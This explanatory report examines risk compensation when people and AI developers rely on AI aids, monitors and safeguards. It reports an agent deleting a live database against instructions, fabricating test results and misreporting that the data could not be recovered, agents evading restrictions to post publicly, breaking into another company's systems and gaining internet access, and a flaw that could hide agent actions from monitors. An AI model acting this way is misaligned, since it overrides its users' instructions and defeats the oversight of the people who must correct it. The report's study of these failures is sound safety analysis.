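Using AI can also affect how well developers can check its work later, because someone who never learned how a piece of software works is unlikely to review it well. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI were not significantly more productive and scored 17% lower on a later test of understanding, reading and debugging code. Those who asked the AI about concepts, or who adapted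 its suggestions themselves, kept up their learning.

### Lost data and outages

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live production database. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent did so despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. Earlier in the project it had made up data and test results.

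The invented test results were a warning, but the agent kept its access to the live database. Instructions are a weak safeguard when the agent is technically able to ignore them. Blocking its access would have prevented the deletion even if nobody was watching. The customer, SaaStr, wrote in a later post, which Yan and colleagues cite, that a new Replit release addressed most of the problems it had met. This suggests a change in the product more than a return to human checking.

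Jost and colleagues mention that, after an outage, Amazon brought in senior engineers to help deal with problems from changes made with generative AI. This adds experienced judgement but takes up the time of the people best able to review difficult code.

Anthropic also lists cases in which agents used by its own engineers deleted shared copies of code after misreading a request, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter the structure of a live database. It built the auto mode classifier, another AI monitor, to block such actions rather than requiring more human approval.

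*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, with some overlap. The 80 are 28% of all the reports, which is within the range of 20 to 40% of Claude Code sessions that run on full automatic approval. This comparison gives no evidence that automatic approval is especially dangerous, but the two figures cover different products and users, and people may choose automatic approval mainly for low-risk work.

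### Compensation, exposure or trust

Exposure has clearly increased. The company in the review study merged far more changes, and Anthropic reports that the share of projects with active coding agents on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Anthropic's users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code.

The evidence for compensation is strongest where a company lets AI review replace human review. If managers would not have allowed those changes through without the AI reviewer, they gave up some of the safety it added in order to merge more. Skimming by the overloaded reviewers is weaker evidence, because they might have skimmed just as much without an AI reviewer.

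For individual users, trust and fatigue explain the rise in automatic approval at least as well as risk compensation does. Anthropic compared people with different amounts of experience, not people with and without a new safeguard. A company could test for risk compensation by giving a random half of its developers an automated check on the agent's actions, keeping the approval prompts for everyone, and measuring how many planted test actions each group refused.

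Even a developer who sensibly weighs effort against output may check too little. Aouad and colleagues show mathematically that when AI help sometimes fails, a more capable AI can lower average output, because people put in less effort. In their model, effort and AI help add up to a total input *x*. Suppose output is 10*x* − *x*²/2 until it levels off at 50, and the developer counts each unit of effort as a loss of 4 units of output. Working alone, the developer does best with 6 units of effort, which produce 42 units of output.

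Now suppose an AI contributes 5 units of input 80% of the time and nothing otherwise, and the developer must choose how hard to work before knowing whether it will contribute. The best choice falls to 2 units of effort. Average output is 40, but would have been 48.4 if the developer had worked as hard as before, so the offset fraction is 1.3. The developer is still better off, having saved 4 units of effort for a small loss of output. A manager who looked only at the average would see a fall of about 5%, but when the AI fails, output is 18, compared with 42 before the AI was added.

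## AI developers who add safeguards to their own models

AI developers decide how capable a model to release and how much freedom to give it. They can train it to refuse harmful requests, restrict who uses it, or have another AI system monitor it. Each safeguard lowers the risk from a given model, but it may also lead the developer to release a more capable model than it otherwise would, or to let the model work unsupervised for longer.

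Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, may be an early example of risk compensation. It made chatbots more reliable, so some companies may have felt comfortable releasing more capable ones.

### A model with one developer

The economist Philip Trammell set out the argument in a simple mathematical model in 2024. It has three quantities:

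- *C* is capability, which covers both how powerful the AI is and how widely the developer deploys it. One more unit of *C* is worth one unit of value to the developer, and *C* = 0 is the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe.
- *S* is the amount of safety work. In the simplest version, people outside the company do this work first and the developer then chooses *C*.
- *k* is how much better the developer thinks life without the risky AI is than a catastrophe.

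The chance of avoiding a catastrophe, called survival, is e^(−C/S). When *C* = 1 and *S* = 2, survival is 0.61. If *S* doubles to 4 and *C* stays at 1, survival rises to 0.78, which is the direct effect of the extra safety work.

The developer gets a value of *C* + *k* if all goes well and 0 in a catastrophe, so its expected value is

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

To find the best *C*, set the derivative with respect to *C* to zero:

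e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0

The first factor is never zero, so the bracket must be. That gives *C* + *k* = *S*, or *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is less than *k*, the developer chooses *C* = 0 and takes no risk. Otherwise, putting *C* = *S* − *k* into the survival formula gives

survival = e^(−(1 − k/S))

A developer with *k* = 0 considers life without the AI as bad as a catastrophe. It chooses *C* = *S*, and the probability of survival is e^(−1), or about 0.37, however much safety work anyone does. The offset fraction is 1, as in Wilde's theory, although this developer has no target level of risk and only weighs benefits against danger.

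With *k* = 1, more safety work lowers survival. When safety work (*S*) doubles from 2 to 4, the developer triples capability (*C*) from 1 to 3, and survival falls from 0.61 to 0.47. Survival would have risen to 0.78 if capability had stayed at 1, so the offset fraction is about 1.8. Survival rises with *S* only if *k* is negative, meaning that the developer would prefer a catastrophe to life without the AI.

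The developer in this example is acting rationally. Its expected value rises from 1.21 to 1.89 because the extra capability is worth more to it than the lost safety. Similarly, if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes in total than there are now.

### How much depends on the survival formula

The full offset at *k* = 0 doesn't depend on the exponential formula. If survival were 1 − C²/S, the developer would choose *C* = √(S/3), and survival would be two thirds whatever the value of *S*. In both formulas, more safety work lets the developer multiply capability by some factor and keep the same survival. It makes added capability less risky, just as Peltzman thought safer cars made fast driving less risky.

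The effect of a safeguard can depend on which model it makes safer. Suppose a developer with *k* = 1 can release a medium model worth 1, with a 90% chance of survival, or a large model worth 3, with a 20% chance. The medium model has an expected value of 0.9 × (1 + 1) = 1.8 and the large one 0.2 × (3 + 1) = 0.8, so the developer releases the medium one. A safeguard that raises the medium model's chance of survival to 99% keeps its full benefit, because the developer still releases that model. A safeguard that raises the large model's chance of survival to 60% raises its expected value to 2.4, so the developer switches to it and the chance of survival falls from 90% to 60%.

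If compensation is the main worry, it is better to add safeguards to systems that developers were going to release anyway. Safeguards for the most dangerous systems are also worth working on, since somebody may release one even without them.

### Developers who are not holding back

The strongest objection to the model is its assumption that developers hold back more capable AI for safety reasons. If a company already releases the most capable AI it can build, better safeguards can't lead it to release a more capable one, so the offset is zero.

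The model can include this reply by capping capability, *C*. The table uses *k* = 1 and compares a developer that can raise *C* indefinitely with one that can't raise it above 3.

| Safety work (*S*) | Survival, no limit on *C* | Survival, *C* at most 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

With the limit, survival falls at first and then recovers, because the developer has no more capability to add once *S* reaches 4. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* reaches the same conclusion with a model of competing companies. It also suggests that safety work may help most when companies care little about safety, since those companies are already at their limit. Small improvements are most likely to backfire with companies that are somewhat careful.

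The limit can move, however. Modeling Cooperation notes that some compensation would return if safer methods encouraged researchers to develop more powerful technology.

Another reply is that much safety research measures how dangerous a model is, and a developer that learns its model is riskier than it thought has a reason to hold back. Shared measurements may also stop the most optimistic company from going ahead when all the others would wait. This reply doesn't apply to safeguards that directly make a model safer, and a reassuring measurement could lead a company to release sooner.

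### When developers compete

Competition gives developers another reason to use added safety to build more capable systems. Suppose two equal developers compete for a prize of fixed value, and the loser gets nothing. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability, and the winner's system avoids catastrophe with probability e^(−C/S), where *C* is its capability and *S* is its safety. Each developer's best choice is *C* = *S*/2, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−1/2), or 0.61, whatever the value of *S*. A single developer certain of the prize would have no reason to take any risk.

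Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe built the more general model behind Modeling Cooperation's web app. In this model, a safety breakthrough lowers the risk of reaching any given level of performance, but companies can respond by taking more risk to beat their rivals. Competition can cancel the whole safety benefit. It can raise total risk only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers that outcome highly unlikely in practice.

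Companies and countries that are behind may behave differently from those in front. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models countries that can deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the country that is behind is not very capable, that country doesn't use the technology until it has caught up. Highly hostile rivals don't reliably show this restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. Companies may not behave like people playing a game, but the result suggests that a safeguard could affect a leader quite differently from a rival that is falling behind.

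Cheaper computing power raises the same problem as better safeguards. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models how safety changes when a government lowers the price of computing power for competing developers. The effect depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing power. If one developer cares much more about safety than the others, subsidising that developer may be the safest policy, depending on how the developers' risks combine.

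None of these models estimates the offset for real companies, but they show that it could exceed 1 even if nobody is careless.

### The dangerous valley

Even a developer that weighs the risks correctly may release a model that is bad for everyone else. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the dangerous valley. A developer will not release a very unsafe model, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too, and a very safe model does little harm when released. A model between these extremes can be safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it but still too dangerous for society.

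Trammell's formula can illustrate the valley. Suppose *k* is 1 for both the developer and society, but society gains only half a unit of value from each unit of capability.

| *S* | *C* the developer chooses | Survival | Expected value to developer | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.51 | 1.54 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 | 1.18 |

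Raising *S* from 1 to 2 helps the developer and harms society. At *S* = 3 society is slightly better off than at *S* = 1, but only because the larger benefits outweigh a larger risk. Guest and colleagues expect the far side of the valley to be mostly safe, and that outcome requires a limit on capability like the one in the earlier table.

One remedy they suggest is a windfall clause, which commits developers to share profits above a very high threshold. If the developer in the example kept only half the value of its capability, it would behave as if *k* were 2. It would then take no risk at *S* = 2, and society would avoid the valley. They also suggest licences that let a regulator block a release, and limits on how many companies can build or obtain the most dangerous models.

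The possibility of bankruptcy widens the valley. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, discusses "judgment-proof" firms, which don't own enough to pay for all the harm they might cause. Such a firm has less to lose from a catastrophe, which corresponds to a lower *k*, so it chooses more capability at every level of safety. Insurance could worsen this problem through moral hazard, or reduce it if the insurer inspects the developer and charges more for greater risk. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favours compulsory catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own together.

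### Restoring access to a long-running model

Events at OpenAI in 2026 allow a rough test of these arguments because the company published several accounts of how it tied access to safeguards. Since the accounts are the company's own, they are better evidence of what it decided than of how much risk remained.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work by itself for very long periods. During limited use by staff, it began doing things that earlier tests had not predicted. In one case, it was told to post results only on an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions so that it could post them on a public website. OpenAI paused access to the model.

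OpenAI then turned these failures into new tests, trained the model to keep to its instructions during long tasks, and added an AI monitor that assesses a whole session and can pause it. The company checked the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

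Whether restoring access was risk compensation depends on the baseline. Risk was higher than during the pause, when nobody was using the model and it couldn't misbehave, but probably lower than during the original period of use, because OpenAI had added safeguards and kept access limited. The original period is the right baseline for an offset fraction, because there was almost no risk for the monitor to reduce during the pause.

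On that basis, there is no sign that OpenAI initially offset the safety benefit by taking more risk. It could still do so by gradually letting more people use the model on longer tasks. OpenAI has also been adjusting the monitor to interrupt users less, and says it is doing so without weakening the safeguards.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds for several kinds of severe harm. If a model reaches the High threshold, the company must not deploy it until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches the higher Critical threshold, the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize those risks during development.

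On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

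Another reason for caution was that in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for the newest models the company meant to deploy. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

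By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical but that its safeguards were good enough for release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It had restarted the large training run four days earlier. OpenAI announced the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, in its *Safety overview* (2026), which described Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

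OpenAI kept the most dangerous features out of the general release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later. It also has a commercial reason to expand access. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue.

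This is close to what Trammell's model predicts. Under its own rules, OpenAI could not have released Astra without the safeguards, so improving them led to the release of a more capable model. Because of the restrictions, users got less than the full increase in capability.

OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules, help show how large the offset might be. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. Suppose the same refusal training would have worked equally well on Sol, and people make the same number of attempts with either model. If each success with Astra does twice as much harm as one with Sol, the offset fraction is about 0.26. If it does 4.8 times as much, the offset fraction is 1.

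Nobody has published a figure for harm per success. Astra can do some things that Sol couldn't, and the test requests may not resemble real attacks. OpenAI also has protections beyond refusals, including software that looks for misuse across conversations. The calculation mainly shows that a large improvement in refusals doesn't by itself prove that net risk fell.

### The pauses

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published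 on 23 October, describes the new offline training environments.

OpenAI's pauses weaken the objection that safeguards can't make developers less cautious because developers aren't holding back anyway. The objection was reasonable in 2024, when Trammell himself thought safety concerns were holding developers back only a little, though he expected this to change. But OpenAI reports that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, which a company already moving as fast as it could would not have done. The restraint may still be modest. The pause in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face incident lasted two weeks, and OpenAI released Astra less than a month after warning that it might be Critical.

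The pauses are consistent with risk compensation. A developer that chooses *C* = *S* − *k* should reduce capability when it discovers that its safeguards are worse than it thought, just as it increases capability when they improve. Stopping after a failure and resuming after a repair fits this rule, but it also fits ordinary good management, in which a company won't take a risk until it can control it. The two differ in how much risk the company accepts after the repair, which can't be determined from the sequence of events.

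### Planned conditions and fading caution

A developer that writes down in advance which safeguards a release requires is planning to accept some risk in exchange for those safeguards. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs, company leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outsiders can at least ask whether the company met its own conditions.

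The trade may still leave people less safe than before. "Sufficiently minimized" has no numerical threshold, so nobody outside the company can check it the way a regulator can check Belgium's target for power reserves. A company could follow such a rule every time and still increase total risk by releasing more models to more people.

The condition also works only if it concerns the right danger. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* questions the assumption that developers choose the safeguards that reduce risk most for their cost. A company under pressure from regulators, staff or the public may instead choose the safeguards that satisfy those groups. If a safeguard does little for safety but makes it acceptable to release a more capable model, the added capability could increase risk by much more than the safeguard reduces it, putting the offset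 far above 1.

Caution can also fade without anyone deciding that it should. Engineers might dismiss alerts faster after months of false alarms, much as users of coding agents get used to approving prompts. Managers might shorten tests because they trust the monitor to catch what the tests miss. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The company could check for fading caution by tracking how quickly staff dismiss these alerts and having someone else recheck a sample. It also has an incentive to economise, because it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

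Guest and colleagues treat a false sense of security as a separate problem from the dangerous valley, because a developer in the valley may know the risk. Their example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which misbehaved publicly in 2023. They suggest the world may have benefited because Microsoft hadn't fixed the chatbot with the training methods of the time. Those methods might not have worked on more capable systems, and the episode made more people aware of the problem without causing much harm.

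A developer that overestimates its safeguards takes more risk than it intends. In Trammell's model with *k* = 0, a developer that thinks its safeguards are twice as good as they are chooses *C* = 2*S*, and the probability of survival falls from 0.37 to 0.14.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. The Straits Times reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October. There is no public evidence that OpenAI gave its models more freedom because it overestimated this monitoring. But if OpenAI relied on the monitoring when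 deciding what access to give them, it would have accepted more risk than it realised.

A developer could measure its own risk compensation with little effort. Before testing a new safeguard, managers would record which model they would release, to whom and with what permissions, both if the safeguard worked and if it didn't. The difference between the two plans is the change in behaviour that the safeguard causes. To calculate an offset fraction, the company would also need to estimate the risk under each plan, preferably with outside evaluators who gain nothing from the release.

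## How AI aids differ from earlier safety devices

Most of what researchers know about risk compensation comes from studies of seat belts, brakes and road markings. AI aids differ from these devices in ways that could make compensation more common or more harmful, though pilots had some of the same problems with automation long before AI.

### Less effort as well as less risk

A seat belt protects drivers but doesn't make driving less work. Many AI aids reduce effort as well as risk, which gives people an immediate reason to rely on them. Having such a reason is one of Hedlund's four conditions for risk compensation.

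In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) analyses how AI assistance could affect safety engineers, who try to list every way a product might hurt someone. If an AI drafts the list, the engineer has to divide the available time between checking the draft and looking for hazards it left out. Siddique guesses, without having measured it, that 60 to 70% of the effort goes on checking, because checking, unlike searching, has a clear end. Managers who see a draft appear within minutes may also shorten the schedule, and some vendors already claim to cut certification work by 60 to 80%.

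Suppose an engineer working alone finds 70% of the hazards, an AI finds 50%, and their misses are unrelated. Together they should find 85%, so the share they miss would fall from 30% to 15%. If starting from the AI's draft cuts the share the engineer finds to 30%, together they find only 65%. They now miss 35%, more than the engineer missed alone, and the offset fraction is 1.3.

AI assistants may also erode skill faster than older automation did. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue that an autopilot mostly takes over control of the aircraft, while an AI assistant takes over judgement, such as deciding whether a lump looks malignant. They cite a test of pilots who had learned to fly by hand but spent most of their careers with automation. The pilots' hand control and instrument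 scanning were rusty but largely intact, but they did much worse at keeping track of where they were and recognising instrument failures. If mental skills fade fastest, assistants that do the thinking should cause the most skill loss. Macnamara and colleagues knew of no study at the time that had tested this prediction with AI, and the later Polish colonoscopy study supports it only weakly.

### Mistakes that move after an update

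People can work well with an unreliable aid if they know where it fails. A driver can learn once that anti-lock brakes take longer to stop a car on gravel. Nobody can list the failures of most AI systems in this way, and people who guess wrong about where an AI fails can do worse than they would without it. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond its abilities.

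Even users who have learned an AI's weaknesses may have to start again when the developer updates it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an online game in which players judged whether 150 objects were defective. An AI gave advice that was right 80% of the time. Players could accept the advice, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves and earn nothing. The AI failed on a recognisable kind of object, such as blue squares, so players could learn when to ignore it.

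After 75 objects, the researchers switched to a version of the AI that was right 85% of the time. In one group, the new version failed only on objects that the old one had got wrong, such as small blue squares, and the players' results improved. In another group, it also failed on objects the old version had got right. Those players did worse than people who had kept the less accurate AI, because they had to learn the new pattern.

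Under these payments, a player who knows the old AI's weaknesses perfectly earns $3.20 per 100 objects by accepting the 80 correct suggestions. If all the new version's mistakes are on other kinds of object, a player who sticks to the old habit still accepts 80 suggestions, but 15 of them are wrong, and the earnings fall to 20 cents. This happens even though the player is no less careful than before, because the habit was safe only with the old AI.

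Players in the game saw immediately whether each answer was right. A radiologist may not hear about a missed cancer for two years, so relearning would take much longer.

Bansal and colleagues tested how often updates cause new errors by training models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was always better overall, but it got right only 40 to 76% of the cases the first had got right. Starting from 200 examples exaggerates the problem, since an established product should change less between versions.

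Developers can reduce the new errors an update introduces by penalising them more heavily in training. This lowers overall accuracy, slightly at first and then more as the developer demands more consistency with the old version. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, improved this trade-off by about 20% on average by tailoring the penalty to individual users.

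### Long periods without failure

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiments on automation complacency. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault.

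*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes such an experiment with 24 adults in more detail. Some participants had a system that caught a constant share of the 16 faults in each ten-minute period, either 87.5% or 56.25%. Others had one that alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. People with the alternating system soon caught over 80% of the faults it missed, while people with a constant system caught far fewer. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up with the alternating group.

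The difference took about 20 minutes to become substantial in the 1993 experiments, and it depended on the participants having other work. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught the faults the system missed very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a later review, likewise concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

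When a company adds an AI monitor and then gives the operator more to do, the company is compensating, and the extra work may make the operator complacent.

These results do not justify making a good AI less consistent to keep people alert. The alternating system caught about 72% of faults on average. If its operator catches 80% of the rest, the two together catch about 94%. A system that consistently catches 87.5% of faults reaches the same total if its operator catches just 55% of what it misses. The 1992 report found better combined results with the alternating system, but the constant group in that comparison included people using a system that caught only 56.25% of faults.

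Even the better system missed two faults every ten minutes, far more often than people would tolerate in a hospital or a car. The experiments therefore can't show what happens to attention after months without a visible failure. Newer tests with AI don't show this either. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the wrong suggestions began after only ten correct ones. The month-long Tesla study comes closer, and it found that drivers looked away more over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that most measured short-term performance on a task, not what happened to patients or health services.

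### AI checkers that share the same errors

One response to an AI that occasionally fails is to have a second AI check it, as many companies now do with code. The second AI catches fewer errors if both systems make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. When the researchers used one model to mark another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

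Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are plausible. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in a study of 38 models, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, the pairs whose writing had the most similar structure averaged 0.167, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models therefore helps, but it doesn't make their errors independent. The correction also matters little to a company relying on a checker, because a fault that both models miss gets through whatever the reason.

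Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the majority answer was sometimes wrong.

AI models' errors are probably more correlated with each other than people's are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites as typical among people. A company that replaces its human reviewer with a second AI may therefore lose more independence than it realises.

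The evidence is less clear for AI that checks work than for AI that answers questions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the problems that AI reviewers found. The overlap was 52.2% between reviews by the same model and 37 to 46% between reviews by different models, so using a different model for the second review helps modestly.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found much less overlap between the errors of three leading models used as checkers: 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. These figures are hard to interpret without the models' error rates. If overlap means the errors two models share as a fraction of all the errors either makes, two unrelated checkers that are each wrong a share *e* of the time would overlap by *e*/(2 − *e*). Chance would therefore produce an overlap of 16% if each was wrong 28% of the time, but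 only 5% if each was wrong 10% of the time, in which case an overlap of 16% would suggest shared weaknesses.

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) directly tested whether making the checker independent of the agent reduces severe errors, but the result was inconclusive. Fixed rules plus an AI checker reduced severe errors by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points compared with access permissions alone. When one model acted as both agent and checker, replacing the checker with a different, larger model changed the rate of severe errors by −2.1 points (95% confidence interval −10.0 to 5.9), a range that includes both a large benefit from independence and a moderate harm.

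When an AI checker shares errors with the agent it checks, its direct effect is smaller than it looks, and a company that doesn't know this can compensate far too much. Suppose a coding agent makes 100 serious faults per 1,000 tasks. The company tests the checker on faults written by people, and it catches 90%, so the company expects 10 faults to remain. But the checker misses 40% of the agent's own faults, so 40 remain. If the company then triples the number of tasks, it expects 30 faults and gets 120, more than the 100 it had before it added the checker. Testing the checker on the agent's real mistakes would have revealed the higher miss rate.

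### What autopilots and alarms already showed

Complacency predates AI aids. NASA's system for classifying aircraft incidents defined it by 1976, and the automation in the experiments of Parasuraman and colleagues was a simple script. The United States Federal Aviation Administration was worried enough about pilots losing manual skill to recommend regular flying by hand. Control-room operators have also long ignored alarms that go off too often for no reason.

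Macnamara and colleagues distinguish sharply between automation, which follows rules that programmers wrote, and AI, which imitates expert decisions. They note that an autopilot typically disengages outside its normal range, so the pilot at least knows there is a problem. Many AI aids give a wrong answer in the same form as a right one, though a faulty gauge does this too.

Long periods of success and the loss of practice are old problems that AI brings into new jobs. The differences more likely to be new are that AI takes over expert judgement, fails in situations nobody can list beforehand, and can change its pattern of failures overnight.

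### Logs of what people do

Risk compensation is also easier to study with AI aids than with earlier devices. The Munich researchers had to use hidden instruments and undercover observers to see how taxi drivers behaved. Software can record from the first day every suggestion, whether the user accepted it and how long the user took to respond.

Researchers don't yet make full use of this. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 41 of the 57 healthcare studies that measured trust in AI relied mainly on self-reports. A few studies in the review recorded how often clinicians overrode the AI or acted on its alerts, which is better evidence of how they use it.

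Logs usually start when the aid is introduced, though, so they don't record how people behaved before. They record that a doctor accepted a suggestion after four seconds but not whether the doctor looked at the image. If overrides fall from 10% to 5%, users may be checking less or the AI may have improved. Researchers can't tell these apart without knowing which suggestions were wrong.

### Remedies and their costs

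The table compares the main remedies.

| Remedy | What it should prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Aids that act only in emergencies | Reliance on the aid in ordinary work | No saving of effort, and sudden interventions |
| Limits on what operators can change | Trading safety for speed or output | Less freedom to deal with unusual cases |
| Regular unaided work | Loss of skill | Some work goes ahead without the aid's protection |
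| Planted test cases | Unnoticed loss of attention | Staff time, and the risk that a planted fault causes harm |

The best evidence is for aids that act only in emergencies, mainly because cars with automatic emergency braking have about half as many rear-end crashes. This approach suits tasks with a clear moment of danger. It is harder to apply to colonoscopy, where a missed polyp causes no visible emergency. The German breast-screening alert is close to an emergency-only aid, since it appears only when a radiologist has judged a highly suspicious image to be normal.

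In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of intervention with 83 people in a racing simulator. A last-resort system leaves the driver in full control until the car is about to reach a point from which nothing could keep it on the track, and then takes over completely. The alternative starts earlier and changes the driver's steering and braking as little as it can. It limits how much of the remaining safety margin the driver can use at each step. If the limit is a tenth, a driver with 10 units of margin can use 1 unit now and 0.9 of the remaining 9 at the next step.

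Drivers felt more in control and more comfortable with the gradual system, and it was at least as safe as the last-resort system. It also leaves less room for risk compensation, because a last-resort system lets a confident driver use up the entire safety margin before it acts. But comfortable help encourages drivers to rely on it, as partial automation does in ordinary cars. The experiment did not test whether drivers grew bolder over months, and it took place in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt.

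The evidence for limits on operators is mostly indirect. People who aren't free to change their behaviour can't compensate, which is Hedlund's fourth condition, so a fixed line speed or a speed cap should work almost by definition. But operators sometimes have good reasons to depart from a rule. If the Swedish radiologists had kept strictly to their instructions for the highest-risk women, they would have sent many more healthy women for tests. Limits on operators also don't constrain their employers' decisions, such as Uber's removal of the second person from its test cars. Shared steering instead gives drivers more to do, but the support for it comes from a survey.

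Regular unaided work is the standard advice for preserving skill, but there is little evidence that it works. In another experiment in the 1992 report, 24 young adults switched between manual and automated work every ten minutes. Automating one task helped with some of the others, and performance didn't suffer when people returned to fully manual work. But each group had only six people, and ten minutes is too short for anyone to lose a skill. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, and their unaided detection still fell. If AI caused that fall, alternating days wasn't enough to prevent it.

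Unaided work can also harm the people it is meant to protect. If AI raises adenoma detection from 28% to 34%, doing one examination in ten without it would miss adenomas in about 60 more of every 10,000 patients. Practice on a simulator or on old cases avoids this but takes staff time. Siddique suggests that the engineer complete an analysis alone before asking the AI what is missing. The engineer then gets both practice and the AI's help on every case, but saves little or no time, and saving time is often why the company bought the AI.

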